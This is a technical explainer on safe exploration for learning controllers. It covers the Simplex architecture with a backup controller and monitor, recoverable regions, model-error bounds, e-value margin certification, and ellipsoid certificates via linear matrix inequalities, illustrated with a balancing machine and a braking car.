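# Safe exploration regions for online learning control under model uncertainty

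## A learning policy with a backup controller

A safe exploration region is a set of states and actions within which a controller may learn by trial and error on a real machine, because a second, simpler controller can still bring the machine to safety from anywhere in the set. The idea comes from control engineering and matters wherever a controller trains while running something that can break or hurt people, since nobody can prove beforehand what such a controller will do.

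The plant is the physical system under control, such as a pendulum, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Its state is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. An action is whatever the controller sets at each step, such as the force of a motor. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The learning policy, usually a neural network, keeps changing through training while the plant runs, and it has no safety guarantee of its own. A backup controller runs alongside it to keep the plant safe and is simple enough for engineers to analyse. At each step, a monitor selects which of the two acts.

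Many learning policies come from reinforcement learning. After each action, the training algorithm receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. To estimate an action's value in a given state, the algorithm needs records of what followed that action there. A policy that only repeats what already works produces no records of other actions, so algorithms explore by deliberately varying the policy's actions, often by adding random noise.

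A simulator can supply many of these trials, but it is only a model of the plant and will be wrong somewhere. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that initial training can hardly cover a large state space thoroughly, whereas training on the running system concentrates on the states the plant visits. So the learner ends up trying actions on the real machine before anyone has measured their effects there. A failed trial can then cause physical damage, as when a rover learning to drive hits something.

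### From live upgrades to learned controllers

The combination of an untrusted controller, a trusted backup and a monitor is known as the Simplex architecture, and it began as a way to upgrade software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories that kept outdated programs because changing them was too risky. In one of its cases, a research department had found a change to a production process that improved yield and quality and needed only minor edits to the control logic. The plant never adopted it because the last attempt to edit that code had shut down the whole process.

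The standard protection against computer faults, which is to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote, doesn't help with this because the copies share the same bugs. Sha and colleagues also observe that upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, since the old majority outvotes them, while upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug. They instead let controllers behave differently so long as each keeps the plant within the same requirements. To demonstrate this, they used a personal computer to control an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a motor keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program as it ran and to add any bugs they liked. These changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*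 (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a plasma deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

The untrusted controller can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, acting as the backup controller, then carried out a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

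More recent work replaces the pilot with a neural network. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this on a pendulum with a rotating arm and on a small rover, running the monitor and the backup in an isolated part of the same chip. They say the arrangement permits, among other things, training a network directly on the physical system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same arrangement for systems that include large general-purpose models, which they describe as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as capable as its makers can manage, but it acts on the plant only while the monitor's conditions hold. The backup can be simple because it only has to brake, hover or abort, not complete the task. A related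 device, the safety filter, checks each proposed action and changes it as little as possible to keep the plant safe, whereas Simplex switches to the backup.

A learning policy also needs to regain control after a takeover. Phan and colleagues describe traditional Simplex as leaving the backup in charge permanently, which would stop the policy from controlling the plant after its first serious mistake. *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) instead describes the return of control as part of the standard scheme, so descriptions of that scheme vary. In the neural version, control returns when a short simulation predicts no new takeover, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not applied to the plant. A simulation predicts where each would have led, and training penalises those that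 would have taken the plant to a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

The penalty made a large difference. On an inverted-pendulum task, Phan and colleagues trained some policies on the backup's replacement for each unrecoverable action, and others on the unrecoverable action itself with a penalty attached. After a million training steps, they tested the policies from 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained only on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. A learner trained only on a backup's corrections can therefore still need the backup after training.

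### Safe now and already lost

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a lorry that has broken down across the road 40 metres ahead. The car has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2a) = 30²/16, or about 56 metres, to stop. Even under full braking, it will hit the lorry at about 16 metres per second. If it were travelling at 20 metres per second, it would need 25 metres and would stop in time.

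A check for whether anything has gone wrong yet would pass the car at either speed. Control engineers therefore distinguish three nested sets.

The safety set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The car is in it at both speeds.

The recoverable region contains the states in the safety set from which the backup controller can keep the plant safe for ever, whatever the allowed model error does. (Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does, and the error bound is the largest such difference the safety proof allows for.) With full braking as the backup, the car is in this region at 20 metres per second and outside it at 30. Phan and colleagues define the region for a ground rover in just this way: the braking distance must be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Their general definition, with model error added, goes as follows.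 Let b(x) be the backup's action in state x, and let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows from action u and model error w. Then the recoverable region R is the largest subset of the safety set for which

f(x, b(x), w) lies in R, for every x in R and every w within the error bound.

Under the backup, then, the plant never leaves R once inside. A set with this property is a robust invariant set.

The exploration region is the part of R where the learning policy may act, together with the actions allowed in each state. It is smaller than R because it leaves out a strip along the edge, which gives the backup time to sense, compute and take effect. In 1995, Sha and colleagues defined a safety margin as the shortest distance between the states of normal operation and the states that cause damage, and illustrated it with a person's distance from the edge of a cliff. For a fast plant, this distance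 overstates the margin, because the last state from which recovery works comes well before the damage.

The state routinely leaves the exploration region, and the backup controller then takes over. If the state leaves the recoverable region, safety is no longer guaranteed, though the plant may still avoid an accident, defined as leaving the safety set, by chance.

The recoverable region depends on the backup as much as on the plant. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is undefined until someone has chosen a controller. A backup that can steer as well as brake might save the car at 30 metres per second. The viability kernel is the largest region that any controller could achieve with the plant's actuators, and a particular backup's region may be much smaller. Hobbs and colleagues call the safety set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for an invariant part of it.

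We can check indirectly that the backup keeps the plant safe for ever. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three methods, requires the backup to keep the plant safe for a fixed time and to bring it, by the end of that time, into a smaller set that the backup never lets it leave. For a car, that smaller set can be standing still at the roadside.

### A machine that balances

A smaller plant makes the arithmetic easier to follow than a car does. Take a machine that has to stay upright, with a single number for its state: its lean x, in degrees. At each step the lean changes according to

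x_next = 1.1x + u + w.

The factor 1.1 makes the machine unstable. Without correction, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 2.2 degrees after one step and 2.42 after two. The action u is the push from a motor, which can shift the lean by at most half a degree per step, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The model error w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a fixed interval, which is the simplest kind of error bound. If the lean passes 6 degrees either way, the machine falls, so the safety set runs from −6 to 6.

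At a lean of 2 degrees, the model predicts that a full push against the lean will reduce it to 1.7 degrees, and the true result is between 1.6 and 1.8. A learning policy might instead push in the direction of the lean to see what happens, and end up between 2.6 and 2.8 degrees. That experiment is worth running only if the machine can still recover from there. The backup controller can be a single rule that pushes against the lean, with full force when the lean is large.

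### Four premises

The argument that the plant stays safe while the policy learns rests on four premises:

1. The model error stays within its bound.
2. The backup controller keeps the recoverable region invariant.
3. The monitor has a good enough measurement of the state.
4. The backup acts in time.

If all four assumptions hold and the plant starts inside the recoverable region, it stays there. At each step, the monitor either passes an action that keeps the next state in the region for every allowed model error, or gives control to the backup, which also keeps it there. The same argument then applies at the next step.

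The safety proof assumes nothing about the learning policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relies on this property. It proves safety using the backup controller and an analysis of uncertainty, and the proof holds for any learned policy. Otherwise, the scheme would be useless for a policy in training, because each update would require a new proof.

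The guarantee requires all four premises to hold together, so it cannot be more probable than the least certain of them. If the error bound holds on nine days in ten, the guarantee covers at most nine days in ten, even with a carefully verified backup controller.

The first premise is about the physical world, so it can stop being true. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees from a model are invalid when the plant departs significantly from that model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Suppose someone hangs a bag on the balancing machine and the true factor becomes 1.15. At a lean of 1 degree the extra error is 0.05, which the bound covers if nothing else is wrong. At 3 degrees it is 0.15, which exceeds the bound. Running the machine near upright might never reveal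 the change.

The second premise needs proof, but much of the literature assumes it. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) criticize the original Simplex papers and many recent ones for assuming a verified backup and correct switching. They call these assumptions very strong and note that the safety guarantees are lost without the verification. The criticism also applies to the shielding method just described, which assumes that a linear backup and its invariant set are available. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated walking robots with interventions from a recovery policy, and its safety results depend on already having that policy. A less demanding approach is for the backup to propose a recovery path at each step, which the monitor checks before relying on it. If the next proposal fails the check, the plant follows the last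 path that passed. Hobbs and colleagues also count this as a route to formal guarantees, but it still needs a set at the end of the path in which the plant can stay. A proof also covers only the safety limits it started from. Shen and Wang consider limits that change during operation. When part of the old region becomes forbidden, the guarantee lapses even though the plant and the backup haven't changed.

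Sha and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the plant's state, and Phan and colleagues assume access to the full state. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past readings is error-prone. Wrong readings can make the backup itself dangerous. For example, the designers of the F-16 system had to make sure that a failed navigation unit would not cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extra monitor that checks for failed or stale sensor signals and blocks interventions that would rely on them.

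The argument above moves in steps and ignores delay, as if measurement, decision and action happened at once. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Others have treated delay as part of the design. Nesti and colleagues warn that the full delay between their two computing domains needs precise measurement because it can destabilise the plant. In the 1995 three-computer version of Simplex, a faulty controller could stay in charge for up to two of the longest sampling periods after its fault became detectable.

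## Bounding the model error

The first premise of the safety argument needs a number. To prove that the backup controller can always recover, engineers have to state how far the plant's next state may land from the predicted one. If f̂(x, u) is the model's prediction for action u in state x, the model error at that step is

w = x_next − f̂(x, u).

An error bound limits w, and its form depends on what the engineers know about the plant.

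### Bounds without probabilities

The balancing machine's bound, |w| ≤ 0.1 degrees at every lean and for every push, is a fixed set. Such a bound requires no theory of where the error comes from, but it must cover the largest error anywhere in the operating range, so it can be wider than necessary elsewhere. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, therefore let the set vary with the state. They also note that a wide bound shrinks the safe region and gives the learner less freedom, while a bound that is too narrow yields a guarantee that may not apply to the real machine.

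Sometimes engineers know the form of the equations and lack only the coefficients. They can then bound the coefficients. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, do this for plants of the form x_next = Ax, where A is an unknown matrix. They start from a set U₀ of possible matrices, defined by linear inequalities on the entries. After k exact observations of a state x_j and its successor y_j, the remaining set is

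U_k = {A in U₀ : Ax_j = y_j for j = 1, …, k}.

For the balancing machine, suppose the true factor lies between 1.05 and 1.15 while the model uses 1.1. The resulting error is at most 0.05 × |x|, which is zero when the machine is upright and 0.2 degrees when it leans 4 degrees. Unlike the fixed bound, this one covers the bag from the earlier example at any lean. Even noisy measurements can narrow the range of possible factors. If the machine leans 2 degrees, receives a push of −0.5 and ends up at 1.78, and all other errors stay within 0.1, then the factor lies between 1.09 and 1.19. Combined with the original range, this leaves 1.09 to 1.15.

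A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the error can change from one point to another. Write z for a state and action together, and g(z) for the error there. Then

|g(z) − g(z₀)| ≤ L × ‖z − z₀‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant and ‖z − z₀‖ is the distance between the two points. Suppose the error at a lean of 2 degrees is 0.03 and L is 0.02 per degree. With the same push at a lean of 5, the error can't exceed 0.03 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.09. The bound is tight near a measured point and loosens with distance.

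### A confidence interval from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers use it to estimate the whole error function g, and the uncertainty of that estimate at each point, from a few noisy measurements. They first choose a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how closely the errors at two points should resemble each other. Usually the kernel is large for neighbouring points and close to zero for distant ones.

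Given measured errors y₁, …, y_n at points z₁, …, z_n, with noise of variance λ², the estimate at a new point z has mean and variance

μ(z) = k_zᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k_z.

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k_z holds those between z and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at k(z, z) and falls as measurements are added near z.

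Take a single measurement on the balancing machine, an error of 0.06 degrees at a lean of 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.02. Let the kernel be 0.01 × exp(−d²/8) for two leans d degrees apart, so that the standard deviation before any data is 0.1. The formulas then give:

| Lean | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Interval μ ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.018 to 0.097 |
| 4° | 0.035 | 0.080 | −0.126 to 0.196 |
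| 6° | 0.008 | 0.099 | −0.190 to 0.206 |

At 6 degrees the measurement has taught us almost nothing.

The factor 2 in the last column is only a habit. A safety proof needs a factor β for which |μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ βσ(z) holds at every point with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the engineer chooses. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use

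β_n = B + 4λ √(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ_n measures how much n measurements can reveal about the function, and B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the kernel can build.) The norm measures complexity: tall or rapidly wiggling functions have a large one. With the kernel above, a single bump of the kernel's own shape, 0.3 degrees high, has norm 3. Before the first measurement, β = 2 allows for errors up to 0.2 and misses the top of that bump.

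This failure is common in practice. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms that tune a controller on the running plant while trying only settings they classify as safe. As far as the researchers know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven β with a constant, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. Their experiments showed that the true function can then leave the interval even in fairly benign cases. Restoring the proven formula fixes this only if B is right. An invalid B led to significant safety violations, and they know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

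*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still lists finding a reliable B that isn't far too large as an open problem. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples accumulate. Fiedler and colleagues avoid B by using the Gaussian process only to choose what to try next and relying on a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise for safety. That seems the better choice for most machines, because an engineer can reason about a Lipschitz constant in physical terms.

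### What the data cannot supply

The numbers in these bounds come from physics, tests and assumptions about smoothness. Physics can limit a motor's torque or a payload's weight, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving Lipschitz constants from physical knowledge or detailed simulation. Tests show how large the error was when someone measured it.

Measurements alone can't establish the worst-case error. Suppose engineers measure the balancing machine's error at a thousand different leans and never find more than 0.05 degrees. The error could still have a tall, narrow spike between two of those leans. Ruling that out requires an assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound, which the measurements can't prove because they are consistent with the spike. Ahmadi and colleagues make the same point about safe learning in general. With no prior knowledge of the plant, any starting state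 might lead straight out of the safety set, so no first experiment is known to be safe.

Random errors are also hard to rule out. If each step independently has a 0.3 per cent chance of a large error, 1,000 steps will contain none about 5 per cent of the time. A clean record of 1,000 steps therefore can't exclude a fault that appears every 33 seconds on average at ten steps per second.

### Every error in the set, or probability 1 − δ

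A worst-case guarantee covers every sequence of errors drawn from the set, including one that an adversary might pick. It holds for a run of any length, as long as the errors stay within the bound.

Koller and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plant stays safe at all times. They contrast this with guaranteeing safety at each time step separately, which is common in predictive control. With δ = 0.001 and ten steps per second, a per-step guarantee allows an average of 36 violations an hour. The all-times guarantee allows violations in at most one run in a thousand, however long the runs last. In a fleet of a thousand machines, each learning from its own data, that still allows one unsafe machine on average, and the model error on that machine may exceed its interval repeatedly.

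The probability δ accounts only for randomness in the measurement noise, not for uncertainty about B or the kernel. When the noise is bounded, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval of the same form that holds with certainty, though still only for functions in the kernel's family. A controller that uses a Gaussian process may therefore have either a probabilistic or a deterministic guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends against using one unqualified safety label for formal results about an abstract model, robustness to bounded disturbances, and safety merely observed on hardware.

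### Dry ground, then ice

Suppose engineers test the car from the previous section on dry tarmac a thousand times and measure braking between 7.5 and 8.5 metres per second squared. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the lorry. Even with the weakest braking measured, it would stop in 20²/(2 × 7.5), or about 27 metres, so the monitor leaves the learning policy in control. But the road here is icy, and the car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs 200 metres to stop and will hit the lorry at about 18 metres per second.

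Neither more dry tests nor a different form of bound would have helped. The fixed set and the parameter range both exclude the icy value. A Lipschitz bound limits how the error varies with speed, position and action, but these can all be the same on dry and icy ground. A Gaussian process with the same inputs is the most misleading, because its intervals are narrowest at the speeds the dry tests covered most thoroughly.

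The engineers could allow for ice from the start, but few people would accept the resulting speed limit in summer. At 40 metres from an obstacle, the car could travel at no more than 32 km/h, compared with 88 km/h under the dry-road bound.

The alternative is to check the bound during the drive by comparing the measured braking with the prediction. This works only if the evidence arrives in time. A car cruising at constant speed puts little load on its tyres, so its motion provides almost no evidence about grip. If it first brakes 27 metres from the lorry, the alarm comes too late, whereas a brief touch of the brakes 250 metres away would leave room to stop. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a monitor can discard a wrong control decision before it reaches the actuators, but can detect a departure from the physical model only through its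 effects, after the plant has moved.

Fisac and colleagues tested such a check on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. They switched on a fan, which produced a disturbance that the vehicle had not encountered before and the model did not include. Without the check, the vehicle could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed for worst-case errors. With the check, the controller detected that the observations no longer fitted the bound and kept the vehicle out of the region where the model had become unreliable.

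They also calculate how long a bound that holds now will go on holding. If the current error lies a distance m inside the edge of the bound, the bound stays valid for at least

Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D) × C),

where L_d and L_D limit how fast the error and the bound vary with the state, and C is the fastest the state can change. With m = 0.04 degrees, L_d = 0.02 per degree, a constant bound (L_D = 0) and a lean that changes by at most 1 degree per second, the controller has 2 seconds. The formula assumes that the error depends only on the state. It gives no warning of an error that jumps while the state stays the same, as when someone turns on a fan.

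Another response is to widen the safety margin when the model's estimated uncertainty is high. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety filter by Yun and Azizan that does this continuously, but notes that if the uncertainty estimate is too low in unfamiliar conditions, the margin will be too small to keep the plant in its safe set.

### Certifying a margin with e-values

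Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, start from a margin that is certainly large enough and use data from the running plant to justify a smaller one. Their controller is a safety filter built on a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on the safe set. The filter allows an action only if

h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x).

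The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of h the plant may lose in one step, and c is the margin for model error. After the step, the controller computes the barrier loss Y, which is how far h fell below its predicted value. If Y is at most c, the margin was sufficient.

For each candidate margin, a statistical test weighs evidence against the hypothesis that Y exceeds c with probability α or more. The evidence E works like a gambler's purse. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

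1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the purse isn't expected to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is then at most δ, however often anyone looks. The value of E is called an e-value. A conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance loses its error guarantee if the experimenter checks after every step and stops at the first good result, which is exactly what a controller needs to do.

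In their worked example, α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so after 62 such steps in a row the evidence passes 20 and the controller certifies the margin. An exceedance multiplies the evidence by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about twelve steps without one.

The certificate concerns the past. It shows, with the stated confidence, that the risk was below α at some moment during the test. In a demonstration on synthetic share prices, the risk for one certified margin later rose above α again. The controller therefore uses a certified margin only if the risk can't since have risen past a higher limit, α₀. This requires two assumptions:

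1. The engineers know a fallback margin that always leaves an allowed action and that the loss never exceeds.
2. They know a limit on how fast the risk can rise as the state, the action and the disturbances change.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of exceeding the margin in use is at most α₀ at every step.

The simulations put a wheeled robot in a maze, with random displacements of up to 1 centimetre per step. The table gives results for α₀ = 0.30, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.20, with 200 runs per method. Quantile tracking is an alternative method that controls only the long-run average of exceedances.

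| Method | Mean margin, share of fallback | Mean time to goal | Steps violating the barrier condition | Runs in which risk passed α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin throughout | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| E-values, loosest limit on rising risk | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, tightest limit | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on how precisely the engineers can limit the rise in risk. When Trakas and colleagues ignored that rise at a similar setting, the risk exceeded its limit in 5.5 per cent of maze runs, or 12 per cent when the disturbances could change ten times as fast. Keeping the full allowance for the rise kept the risk within its limit, but with the faster changes the controller stayed at the fallback margin and gained nothing.

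Every certified run reached the goal without touching an obstacle, but the theory doesn't guarantee that. The paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within T steps by δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T − n₀), where n₀ is the earliest step at which a certificate can appear. With the settings in the table, n₀ is 7 and the bound reaches 1 at step 12, which is 2.4 seconds into a mission of about 51 seconds. Keeping the added risk over all 256 steps to 5 per cent would require an α₀ of about 0.0002. At δ = 0.05, certifying this α₀ would take about 15,000 clean steps, or 50 minutes of driving.

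The method would not have saved the car on the ice either. A fallback margin measured on dry ground violates the first assumption, and a sudden change of surface can violate the second. The e-values reduce the drawback of a cautious bound, but someone still has to supply that bound.

### Unknowns without a bound

Critics object that the most important errors are the ones nobody thought to bound. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing work can't deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned parts, partly because these systems operate in open, changing environments that are hard to analyse systematically. They favour statistical guarantees, backed by monitoring and by reliability estimates from operating records. Their concerns about the size and opacity of neural networks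 matter less here because the safety proof assumes nothing about the learning policy. Their concern about open environments still applies, since the backup controller drives on the same ice as the learning policy.

Defenders of the approach reply that the guarantee is conditional and that observing the plant can test the condition. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives run-time monitors from a verified model, along with a proof that they are correct. The monitors check whether the plant still behaves as the model allows. While it does, the model's safety proof also applies to the plant. Related work uses such monitors with a reinforcement learner and steers the plant back towards safety when it leaves the well-modelled range.

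A check can show that the bound on the model error has failed, but passing it does not guarantee that the bound will hold at the next step or in states the plant has not yet visited. The check and what it protects can also fail together. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback behind it.

How early a monitor detects a model error depends on what it measures. On the balancing machine with the bag, a monitor that compares each error with the fixed bound of 0.1 raises no alarm until the lean passes 2 degrees. The error is already 0.02 at a lean of 0.4 degrees, so if other disturbances are small, a monitor that tracks the ratio of error to lean can detect the bag while the machine is still nearly upright.

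## Certifying a region of states offline

Once engineers have an error bound, they can work out the recoverable region before the learning policy takes its first action. The resulting certificate consists of a set of states, a backup controller, and a proof that the controller keeps the plant in the set. It supplies the second premise of the safety argument.

Certifying a set of states S requires proving that it is robustly invariant, meaning that from every state in S, the backup's action leads to another state in S for any error within the bound. Checking a single step is enough, so there is no need to simulate the plant indefinitely. S must also lie inside the safety set. Any set that meets both conditions is part of the recoverable region. A certificate that covers only some of the region is still valid but less useful, because the monitor will call the backup in states where the learning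 policy could safely have continued. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) studies such regions for linear plants with limits on state and action.

### How far the machine can lean

The balancing machine follows x_next = 1.1x + u + w, with pushes of up to 0.5 degrees and errors of up to 0.1. Take the leans from −c to c as a candidate set and look at its edge, where the machine is hardest to hold. At a lean of c, the backup can do no better than push back with full force, and in the worst case the error adds 0.1 in the direction of the lean. The machine stays in the interval only if

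1.1c − 0.5 + 0.1 ≤ c,

which simplifies to 0.1c ≤ 0.4, so c is at most 4. At smaller leans the motor has force to spare, and the same sum applies on the other side. The recoverable region therefore runs from −4 to 4 degrees, although the machine doesn't fall until it passes 6.

Suppose the machine leans 4.1 degrees. With a full push and the worst error, the next leans are 4.11, 4.121 and 4.133. The distance beyond 4 grows by a tenth at each step, and the machine falls after 32 steps, or just over three seconds at ten steps per second. A fall from 4.1 requires the error to push outward by nearly its full amount at almost every step. With no error, the machine would recover from any lean below 5, so it recovers from most excursions past 4. The certificate excludes those leans because it must also hold for runs in which the error keeps pushing outward.

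For a general error bound W, the same calculation gives

c = 10 × (0.5 − W).

Each extra 0.1 degrees in the bound moves the edge of the region in by 1 degree. This factor of 10 comes from the machine's instability. An uncorrected lean grows by 0.1 of its size in one step, and 1/0.1 is 10. If the bag from the earlier example raises the growth factor to 1.15 and other errors stay within 0.1 degrees, the edge moves in from 4 degrees to 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7 degrees.

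The region disappears once W passes about 0.45, slightly before the formula reaches zero at W = 0.5, where the worst error cancels the motor's full push. At W = 0.48, for example, the formula gives a region of 0.2 degrees either side of upright, but a single error can carry the upright machine out of it. With no region left, no backup can guarantee safety, and the engineers need a stronger motor or a better model.

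### An ellipsoid and a linear backup

Most plants have more than one state variable. A pendulum on a cart has four (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation rate), so the edge of its recoverable region is a surface in four-dimensional space, usually with no simple formula. The oldest method in the Simplex literature approximates the region with an ellipsoid inside it. Seto and Sha developed this method in a 1999 technical report, *An Engineering Method for Safety Region Development*. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, describe this line of work as computationally efficient but limited to linear plants with linear backups.

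A linear plant has the form x_next = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are known matrices. The backup is u = Fx, where the matrix F, the gain, sets how hard it pushes for a given deviation. To prove invariance, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its resting state and shrinks while the backup is in control. The usual choice is

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that V is positive everywhere except at x = 0. For a machine with lean p and lean rate q, V could be p²/16 + q²/4. The states with V ≤ 1 then form an ellipse that reaches 4 degrees in lean and 2 degrees per second in rate. With more variables the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid.

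Without model error, it is enough that V shrinks by some factor α below 1 at each step:

V((A + BF)x) ≤ αV(x).

*Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) reports that the original approach included limits on the action but no disturbances. Ignoring disturbances would be dangerous on the balancing machine. With W = 0, the method can certify leans of up to almost 5 degrees, but from a lean of 4.5 degrees, errors of 0.1 can topple the machine in 15 steps, even against a full push.

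To include the error, split its effect from the backup's. For any positive number φ,

V((A + BF)x + w) ≤ (1 + φ) V((A + BF)x) + (1 + 1/φ) V(w).

Let κ be an upper limit on V(w), and require the backup to satisfy a slightly stronger decrease condition, (1 + φ) V((A + BF)x) ≤ αV(x). Then

V(x_next) ≤ αV(x) + (1 + 1/φ)κ.

A plant that starts with V ≤ 1 keeps V ≤ 1 if α + (1 + 1/φ)κ ≤ 1, which means that the backup reduces V in each step by at least as much as the error can increase it.

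What remains is to find P and F. The decrease condition, written for matrices, is

(1 + φ)(A + BF)ᵀP(A + BF) ≺ αP,

where M ≺ N means that N − M is positive definite. This is awkward to solve because the unknowns multiply each other. Two changes of variable help: Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ. Multiplying both sides by Q, on the left and on the right, turns the condition into

(1 + φ)(AQ + BR)ᵀQ⁻¹(AQ + BR) ≺ αQ.

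Only the inverse Q⁻¹ now stands in the way, and a standard result called the Schur complement removes it. For single numbers with d > 0, the result is that m > n²/d exactly when the matrix with rows (m, n) and (n, d) is positive definite. The matrix version turns the decrease condition into

[αQ, (AQ + BR)ᵀ ; AQ + BR, Q/(1 + φ)] ≻ 0,

with the semicolon starting a new row of blocks. Once the engineer has fixed α and φ, every entry is linear in Q and R. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex constraint that standard software handles reliably. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, use an inequality of exactly this form, in a design that solves it afresh while the plant runs.

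The physical limits go in the same way. If the safety set requires |cᵀx| ≤ 1 for some vector c, the largest value of cᵀx on the ellipsoid is √(cᵀQc), so the constraint is cᵀQc ≤ 1. For one motor with limit u_max, the largest push that the backup will request on the ellipsoid is √(RQ⁻¹Rᵀ). The Schur complement turns the requirement that this stay within u_max into

[u_max², R ; Rᵀ, Q] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ also allows equality. The limit κ needs some care because V(w) depends on P, which nobody knows until the solver has finished. If the engineers know that the length of w is at most W, they can add Q ⪰ (W²/κ)I, which makes the ellipsoid wide enough in every direction for the error to be small beside it. Mao and colleagues instead assume that some κ holds for the matrix the solver returns, and someone then has to check that it does.

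Many ellipsoids may satisfy all these constraints, so the solver looks for the largest. Its volume is proportional to the square root of det Q, so the solver maximises log det Q. Under LMI constraints this problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. The backup's gain is then F = RQ⁻¹, and the monitor checks whether a measured state x satisfies xᵀPx ≤ 1.

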